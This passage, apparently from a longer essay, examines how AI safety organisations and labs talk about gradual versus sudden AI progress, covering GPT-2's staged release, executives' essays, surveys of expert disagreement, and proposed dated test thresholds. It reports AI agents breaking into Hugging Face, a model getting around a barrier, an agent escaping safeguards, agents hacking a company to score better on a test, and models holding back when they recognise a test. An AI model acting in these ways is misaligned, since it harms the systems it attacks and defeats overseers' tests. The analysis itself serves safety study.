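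Working out how to give such an AI good goals might also take a long time, even with plenty of trial and error. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work on this before they discover exactly how the cortex learns, and he thinks they already know enough to begin. In his view, the drives that make people seek food or friendship come mainly from older parts of the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem, so studying those could help, while more detail about the cortex would hardly help.

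This partly answers the worry about unknown architectures, because it suggests that researchers can make progress once they know the general type of design. But it relies on that type being the one that gets built. If language models lead all the way to advanced AI, George's expectation looks more plausible, since millions of people use the prototypes and report their faults. Work on brain-like drives would then be less useful than work on the models companies are already building.

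Even then, the long lead time would remain a problem. If the most dangerous period lasts 18 months, a four-year research project has to begin at least two and a half years before that period. Nobody will have the most relevant systems to study at that point, and researchers who wait for them will have time to finish only shorter projects.

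## How safety organisations speak about gradual progress

Safety organisations (charities, institutes, public bodies and company teams whose stated task is safety work) need support early, because a four-year research project has to begin before the danger is obvious. How they describe progress affects whether they get that support. People who see AI get slightly better with each release may stop listening to warnings of a sudden jump, but describing the danger as gradual may lead them to conclude that there is plenty of time.

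An old exchange on LessWrong shows the first difficulty. One reader could imagine a machine someday understanding an English sentence, but found a superintelligence in control of the Earth hard to believe. Another replied that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding the sentence. Someone then pointed out that people might once have said the same about playing good chess, and would almost certainly have been wrong. Chatbots now handle ordinary English well, and people still control the Earth. The "only modestly harder" claim may still prove right about where AI ends up, but anyone who took it as a forecast has had reason to discount the next warning.

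### The Singularity Institute and its critics

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong contributor criticised the Singularity Institute and urged its staff to pay more attention to how they came across. A month later, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the contributor admitted to making the same mistake in some later posts, whose tone had put off the people they were meant to persuade. In 2014 the contributor added that the original post relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute and no longer applied to it.

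One participant in those years had a related worry that the institute would raise another false alarm. They thought earlier false alarms had given general AI research a bad reputation. They wanted to win over educated people a few at a time, until studying threats to human survival was as respectable as studying physics.

Readers also objected to the wording of Alexander Kruel's questions to AI researchers. One feared that the questions would mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about risk. Another thought the phrase "human-level intelligence" led even well-informed people to picture a humanlike machine from science fiction and criticise that. The second reader proposed nearly the same wording Kruel later adopted.

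In one of the answers these readers were commenting on, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called the question about rapid self-improvement "rather silly". In another, Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, replaced "human-level" with the ability to do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He put the chance of machines reaching that point at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Although he expected progress to be gradual, he thought safety work should start at once with a "little more" money and grow to "vastly" more as AGI came closer.

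Both men were asked the same questions, so their answers can't show how much the wording mattered. The audience mattered too. Some readers were so scornful of the experts that one respondent apparently remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

By 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, was concentrating on technical research. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Holden Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser whether they were reaching the right people. Yudkowsky replied that he was gathering researchers, not people who would influence others. He had little hope of approaching a random AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its system safe, because the project would need to have been far more concerned about safety from the beginning.

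Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, pointed out that if builders have to design safety in from the start, researchers need to do less technical work but much more outreach, and that the reverse is true if builders can add safety later. Yudkowsky thought safety had to be designed in from the start, yet MIRI was putting its effort into research. By the same reasoning, a person who expects many prototypes, and thinks builders can add safety to a late one, has less need to persuade them today.

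MIRI has since directed its message more towards the general public. In their 2025 book for ordinary readers, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities, because they argue that gradual progress can also lead to a test that humanity has only one chance to pass.

### GPT-2, the warning that people later called excessive

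Dario Amodei also took part in the 2013 conversation, a year before he joined the AI field. He doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because its builders couldn't understand some of its parts. By February 2019 he was at OpenAI, where he was one of seven people who signed *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (learned settings) and could write a page or more of coherent text. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

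The company called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's longer account, explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The smallest version had 117 million parameters. OpenAI released a version with 345 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, and gave selected partners the larger versions early.

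According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part that year. One of them announced that he would publish his copy as an act of defiance. When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It had kept to its schedule so that future developers would have a complete example of a staged release.

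The stages did produce evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions on a ten-point scale:

| Version of GPT-2 | Average credibility | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (about 355 million parameters) | 6.07 | |
| Large (774 million) | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| Full (1.5 billion) | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each version of GPT-2 had roughly twice as many parameters as the one before, but the last doubling increased the credibility of its text much less than before. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of the model's potential for spam and phishing. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about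 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

Critics attacked OpenAI's announcement at least as much as its decision to withhold the model. EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not the decision was right, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute that made a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that others suspected a publicity stunt.

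In 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive in one discontinuous moment. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, rejected this explanation on X. He wrote that the launch was "100% consistent" with the company's current approach of releasing models and learning from them, and that no part of it depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

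The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The GPT-2 announcement gave ordinary misuse as the reason and didn't mention AGI. OpenAI's version has some support too. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that year that a field trying to build AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So GPT-2 was partly practice for AGI, but practice is useful whether AGI comes suddenly or gradually. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Brundage was defending work he had signed and OpenAI was defending frequent releases that bring in money.

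### What a false alarm costs

The full model reached the public about nine months late, and OpenAI lost some credibility with researchers. In 2025, people cited the episode to argue against similar caution. thezvi objects that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. Critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, which could not be undone, when nobody knew what it might do.

A sensible precaution will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. If the harm a model might cause is fifty times the loss from withholding it, withholding it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above 2%. A developer that withholds models right at that threshold will look wrong 49 times out of 50.

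Suppose a developer correctly gives each of five models a 10% chance of serious misuse. The chance that none is seriously misused is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A sceptic who put the chance of misuse at 0.1% per model would give that outcome a 99.5% probability. Five releases without serious misuse should therefore increase the odds that the sceptic is right by a factor of only about 1.7, although many people will think the developer has given five false alarms.

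OpenAI gave no probability when it warned about GPT-2 in 2019, so nobody can now work out whether the warning was too strong. It also should have separated the claim that GPT-2 might be dangerous from the claim that models of this kind would become dangerous as they improved. The lack of known misuse in 2019 is evidence against the first claim but hardly affects the likelihood of the second.

### Smooth curves and urgent ones

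The best-known account of gradual change is Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses people and transforms the world. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that wonders soon become routine. He wrote that progress always looks vertical when we look forward and flat when we look back, but is "one smooth curve".

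Exponential growth looks the same from any starting year. If ability doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times higher in ten years and was about a thousandth as high ten years ago. A curve of this shape can pass a dangerous threshold without any visible bend. Altman's opening image implies such a threshold. He wrote that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns, and a traveller could cross the horizon of a large enough black hole without noticing anything unusual.

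Altman wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also warned that a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users. But he treated people's ability to get used to almost anything as good news, when it can also make them ignore a growing danger. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was "for everything to be not fine". A more sympathetic newsletter, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, also described the essay, including its title, as an attempt to persuade.

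Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has used gradual progress to argue for acting quickly. According to Semafor, in a January 2026 essay he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, and thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed out that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His argument requires only that AI improves faster than governments can respond, which can happen without a sudden jump in capabilities.

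### What the companies said after the summer of 2026

OpenAI at first described gradual deployment in its usual terms. On 20 July 2026, a day before it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about the persistent model that had got around a barrier during internal use. OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This was a fair conclusion about that model, since limited use had exposed a fault that the tests missed, but it was awkward as a general lesson that week because other OpenAI agents had done damage outside the company.

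A few days later Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected the result to be hugely positive. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, who doubted this, saying that the agents had not set their own goals or sustained themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that on Altman's gradual account, people could take each new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Altman's claim is therefore not much use as a warning, because every new model would seem to confirm it.

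By September, OpenAI's chief scientist expected "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" within a few years and called for "extreme caution" (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He didn't strictly contradict Altman, since progress that is smooth on average can still include jumps, but he gave readers a much stronger reason to act than Altman did.

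Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down, but added that "Progress will still seem fast". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also warned in the essay that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

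All these speakers had something to gain from their message:

| Speaker | Message | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, around 2012 | AI may go quickly from human ability to far beyond it | A charity needs donors who believe its cause is serious and neglected |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Text generators may be too dangerous to publish at once | A warning draws attention to a new model |
| Altman, 2025 | Change will be huge but gradual | OpenAI needs the public to accept frequent releases |
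| Pachocki, 2026 | More jumps are likely, so be extremely careful | OpenAI offers its own strongest models as a defence against other AI |
| Amodei, 2026 | Developers must slow down | A common slowdown could protect a leading company's position |

Writing about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks why the industry should police itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that some readers called Amodei's essay marketing and others thought it far too weak. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

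A speaker's interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a warning false. It helps to check whether the speaker gives something up. OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic by delaying training for six weeks, than a company gives up by publishing an essay. This check is imperfect, because a company may withhold a model that isn't ready and describe the delay as caution. Outsiders can better tell the difference if they can inspect the model and the decision.

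### Four ways to speak about progress

Safety organisations can warn of a jump, since people often respond more readily to an event than to a trend. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, an American admiral dismissed it as a "hunk of iron", but by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. The United States also responded to the shock by racing, which shows the danger of this approach. And if the next few models are only slightly better than the last, each will seem to refute the warning. Supporters can answer that they mean a sudden loss of the ability to correct mistakes, and that gradual gains in test scores don't count against this. That is a good answer, but then they should say "point of no return" instead of "jump".

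An organisation can instead speak of gradual risk. This matches what most people see, and they can take it seriously without believing that superintelligence will arrive overnight. But listeners may assume that small harms will come first and leave time to react. Amodei's comparison with slow institutions partly corrects this, because a steady trend is urgent if laws take longer to pass than models take to improve. The comparison still leaves out failures that first appear when people can no longer reverse them. Anyone who thinks such failures are possible gives an incomplete warning by speaking only of gradual risk.

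Presenting both possibilities conditionally is more accurate. The trouble is that "if progress is smooth, then this; if not, then that" can sound evasive, and a journalist with room for one sentence will choose the half that makes the better headline. An organisation can reduce this problem by putting what it wants done first and the uncertainty second. These two statements are accurate whether takeoff is slow or fast:

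> "Developers should have safeguards ready before they train an AI that could do most AI research without people, because we do not know whether the next stage would take years or weeks."

> "Earlier AI systems can teach us a lot, but good behaviour in a weaker system does not prove that a stronger one will be safe."

Both sentences are short enough to quote whole, and neither implies that progress will jump or that a warning will come. An organisation could test such wording before using it by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups, then asking them whether a dangerous system might arrive without an earlier disaster. Alarm alone would be a poor measure of success, because a misleading message can also be alarming. The test would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

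The last policy is to publish dated thresholds that outsiders can check. Amodei's warning about hijacked computers comes close, because it has a period attached, from March to September 2027. But he said what agents *could* do, so a quiet year would not show that he was wrong. A better version, here with invented figures, would be:

> "In March 2027 the best model we tested completed 14 of the 20 steps in our simulated attack on a company network. We think there is a 60% chance that a model will complete all 20 by December. If one does, we will ask developers to stop giving such models internet access until outside testers have approved their safeguards."

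Such a forecast defines in advance what would count as a warning, and it gives a probability that people can later compare with the organisation's other forecasts. Either a gradual or a sudden rise can cross the threshold. But on a test where scores rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3, annual checks would be far too rare. Testers would have to repeat the measurement with each major model, including unreleased ones.

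Critics can reply that the chosen test may never reveal the danger. A model might recognise the simulation and hold back, or a company might treat 19 steps as permission to continue. These are serious problems, and more tests only partly solve them. The organisation should therefore publish the threshold together with the second conditional sentence above, so that nobody takes a result below it as proof that the model is safe.

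The conditional wording and the dated thresholds seem better together than either simple story. They would also make it easier to follow Nilsson's 2012 advice to increase safety spending as AGI comes closer, because a funder could agree in advance which result would trigger each increase.

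## How the main positions weigh the same evidence

Even people who agree on a threshold beforehand can disagree about what it means when a model crosses it. Five positions cover most of the debate over gradual development. Their supporters accept many of the same recent facts but disagree about how much can be inferred from them about systems nobody has built yet.

### What each position accepts and rejects

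Yudkowsky and Soares expect a decisive threshold. They accept that capability may rise smoothly up to it and that weaker systems can teach researchers a lot, but they reject trial and error as a way to get past it.

Christiano and many other safety researchers expect gradual change and still think the risk is high. They accept that people get only one first critical try. They think earlier experiments can prepare people for it, but they don't assume that companies will run enough of them in time.

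Developers who rely on iterative deployment, most prominently OpenAI, accept that nobody should deploy a superintelligence they cannot control. But they reject withholding every weaker system until somebody can prove it safe.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but deny that the economy would change suddenly as a result. For example, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

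Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and others worry most about harm that accumulates slowly. They accept that perhaps no model will ever rebel, but they don't think that would make people safe. They can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread through institutions step by step, but they think that spread is how the harm would happen.

Many people combine parts of these positions. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, predicts continuous progress, as Christiano does. But it also predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates that research, so it too includes a threshold.

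### Six pieces of evidence

The table gives a typical reading of each piece of evidence for each position. Not every supporter would accept the one in their column.

| Evidence | Decisive threshold | Gradual but dangerous | Iterative deployment | Normal technology | Slow accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth capability indices | A smooth curve can cross a threshold without bending | Researchers will have strong but imperfect systems to study | The next model will probably resemble this one | An index tracks methods, and their effects come much later | Each step looks too small to refuse |
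| Sudden gains on single tests | A dangerous ability could arrive just as quickly | Testers must check every new model | Companies should release in stages | High scores are a poor guide to real work | People may hand over a task soon after AI masters it |
| Faults that developers find and fix | The fixes worked where failure was survivable | Encouraging if the fix removed a cause | The method works | Engineers improve most products this way | Companies fix what annoys customers, and lost influence may not |
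| Evaluation awareness | Tests will fail when people need them most | A serious problem, but researchers can already study it | Limited real use can reveal what tests miss | Another reason to prefer trials in real settings | A model could pass every test honestly and still displace people |
| The 2026 break-ins | A stronger agent might have left nobody able to respond | A useful warning, because the damage was small | A costly lesson that improved safeguards | Better security and regulation can reduce such accidents | Dramatic events distract people from slower harm |
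| The training pauses | Too short, and each company could end its own | Valuable if researchers use the time well | Companies do slow down when the evidence requires it | Companies respond to accidents, as other industries do | Companies paused after incidents, which slow harm may never produce |

Proponents of each position can account for all the evidence in the table. This should make readers a little suspicious, because a view that fits any evidence predicts very little.

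Some positions explain the evidence less convincingly than others. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from deployment, but the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Developers can say they learned from that attack, but another OpenAI agent escaped in September, after the company had tightened its safeguards. Anyone who thought competition would never let a company stop has to explain two training halts and a shelved model.

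People who expect a decisive threshold can reconcile the table with their view most easily, but this is partly because they expect most of the important evidence to arrive too late. Each fault that developers fix should still reassure them a little, by an amount that depends on what they think the early stages of a catastrophe would look like.

### Why one fact moves people by different amounts

The numbers in this example are invented. Two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. They then learn that small failures occur and that developers fix them. Both would give this a 90% chance of happening if no catastrophe were coming.

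One of them expects a decisive threshold and thinks the world would look much the same on the way to catastrophe, so she gives the fact a probability of 0.8 in that case. The other relies on iterative deployment. He thinks that people heading for catastrophe would probably be failing to fix their small problems as well, and he gives the fact a probability of only 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives her

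$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

and gives him

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.08$$

Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 18%, and his falls from 20% to about 8%. The size of each drop depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if catastrophe is not coming. Her ratio is 0.89 and his is 0.33. She would need more than nine such facts, each independent of the others, to bring her estimate as low as his is after one.

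His view also means he should be more alarmed than she is if the fact turns out to be false, whether because no small failures come to light or because developers can't fix them. His estimate would then rise to about 64%, and hers to only 33%. So a developer who is greatly reassured by successful fixes should be very worried when a fix fails. He isn't following the formula if he treats successes as strong evidence but failures as bad luck.

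Both sides do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether a world heading for catastrophe would look different early on from one that isn't. More examples of chatbots whose faults were fixed will hardly settle that.

### Where the arguments separate

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree* that this sort of disagreement is common. They analyzed almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately split each guest's statements about AI into premises and conclusions, and a third combined their results.

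The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The arguments in each pair came from different speakers, and in 82% of the pairs the conclusions were incompatible.

Koçak and colleagues were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all their other disagreements. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, and 11% values. Only 19% concerned current or past facts, although such facts made up 39% of the premises.

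Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models summarised the guests fairly, but weaker evidence that the models correctly found where two arguments diverge, because the students did not check that step.

One of the pairs comes very close to the dispute over prototypes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that gradual, iterative development and countermeasures would keep the risks manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, argued that existential risks allow no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. According to the models, they disagree at root about three things:

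- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the long history of countermeasures applies to failures that nobody can recover from

Four further disagreements between them follow from the one about gradualness.

The models also grouped the arguments into 143 causal mechanisms across debates about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. The mechanism they labelled "Iterative development builds AI safety controls" contained only two arguments, from two speakers. Ten speakers made the broader claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. On the pessimistic side, three speakers argued that people cannot learn alignment by trial and error because the first failure may be fatal, and twelve argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate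 humanity.

Podcast guests on both sides seldom argued about prototypes directly. This may show that people debating AI in public concentrate on whether superintelligence is coming at all, and give much less attention to what could be learned on the way there. It doesn't show that the argument is weak or that few developers believe it, since podcast guests are not a sample of the people who build AI.

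### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute had people on opposing sides of the AI risk debate answer each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 22 people for eight weeks in spring 2023. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). The other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended these specialists, so they don't represent specialists in general.

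| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussion | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, afterwards | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Some severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

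The concerned group changed its forecasts somewhat, but not mainly because of the sceptics. Three of the six members who lowered theirs said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the disagreement is about pace. The sceptics also thought AI could be dangerous, but they believed the world usually changes slowly and spread the danger over many centuries. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. So a person can expect much more gradual change than the concerned group does and still want a lot of safety work.

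Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary AI skills were not strong cruxes.

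The two groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. The break-ins of 2026 are close to what the sceptics asked for. But agents that hack a company to do better on a test are not clearly seeking power, so a sceptic could reasonably change their view only slightly.

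The team published an account in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, but most of its questions will not have answers until 2030. A group that turns out to be right about 2030 may still be wrong about 2100.

### Whether knowledge explains the gap

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps some are unworried because they haven't studied the subject. Field cites personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe, nicknamed "P(doom)", as far apart as 99% (Yampolskiy) and effectively zero (LeCun). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the two camps that Field identified, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

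People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the link between knowledge and concern could run in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's project also makes it hard to attribute scepticism simply to a lack of knowledge. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group, and learned to summarise their opponents' arguments well, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

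Specialists who have studied AI safety for years disagree too. The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so they predate reasoning models. Seven interviewees accepted to some degree the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence.

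Four people thought a very fast takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely. Three called the point when AI can do AI research a critical threshold, but two of them disagreed about how long the transition to out-of-control superhuman systems would take. David Krueger found it highly plausible that it would take under a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected it to take between several months and a couple of years.

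Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so people who expect a decisive threshold were probably underrepresented in this group. The interviewer also warned that when seven people accepted a view, the other ten hadn't necessarily rejected it, because not every subject came up in every conversation.

### What two opposing camps could agree on

In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Their joint statement from that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement.

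Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. By strong AGI they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it arrived that soon, their view of AI as normal technology would have failed or stopped being useful. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

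Both sides also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that tests will often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep AI away from independent control of critical systems, and they thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Their remaining disagreement is about what happens when alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help contain the damage, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

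This agreement is useful for policy, because auditing, reporting and whistleblower protection make sense to both camps. But it also means several striking events would not help anyone choose between them. Both camps thought AI might outscore the best people on most existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, so the steep rise in scores on that test in 2026 fits both views. Neither camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

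One part of the statement already looks doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that couldn't operate autonomously for long, and that partial automation would not speed up research dramatically. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing nearly twice as fast, but people can disagree about whether that counts as dramatic. The *AI 2027* team had added a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, so these developments are easier to reconcile with their view.

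The *AI 2027* side and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly about what comes afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world experience, among other things, to hold back such a loop. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

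### Reactions to the summer of 2026

Some prominent reactions to the attack on Hugging Face fitted views people already held. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argued that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. She heads CSET, the Georgetown technology policy centre, and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are almost unavoidable in systems whose many parts affect each other quickly and in ways nobody fully understands. Perrow thought people should abandon a few such systems, so his view is less comforting than "normal technology" sounds.

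People who consider AI a normal technology could also see the attack as part of a pattern found in other industries. The journalist Derek Thompson reports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did in the United States. That comparison is fair for break-ins with limited damage. It depends on society surviving the chaotic period, though, and people who expect a decisive threshold deny that it will.

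OpenAI's position changed more visibly. The company still releases models to learn from them, but since its November requirements it has treated the period before release as dangerous in itself. This brings it closer to the researchers who expect gradual change and rate the risk high.

A commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Whether this has happened depends on how well the assistant has to work. Current agents can do long jobs on a computer, but they still fail often enough that he could fairly say the condition has not been met.

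### Observations that would separate the positions

Another year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, because all five positions expect most years to pass without one. Other observations would be more informative:

| Observation | Who would expect it | Whom it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard from one model still works, unchanged, on a far more capable one | Developers who rely on iterative deployment | People who expect many safeguards to fail together at a threshold |
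| Research keeps accelerating while staff and computing power stay the same | People who expect a self-sustaining threshold | People who see AI as a normal technology |
| Models make clumsy attempts to gain power long before they could succeed | Researchers who expect gradual change | People who expect misaligned models to wait until they can win |
| Models behave worse in real use than in tests, and the gap grows with ability | People who expect tests to fail near the threshold | Developers who rely mainly on tests |
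| People review fewer and fewer important decisions, although the models obey them | People who fear slow accumulation | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs |

Catching many clumsy attempts to gain power would be evidence against the view that models will wait, but catching none could mean either that they are waiting or that they have no wish for power. Research speed is also hard to interpret, because companies keep adding computing power and outsiders have to estimate how fast research would have moved without it.

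The test of old safeguards is probably the most practical, and it bears most directly on whether prototypes make advanced AI safer. A company could take each safeguard that worked on its last model, apply it unchanged to the next one in an isolated setting, and count how many still worked. If 95 of 100 safeguards still worked after one generation and 94 after the next, developers would have better grounds for confidence than any list of repairs. A fall from 95 to 60 would suggest that safeguards were carrying over less reliably, and developers could learn this while the models were still too weak to do irreversible harm. Even a steady record would not cover safeguards against abilities that no model has yet had.
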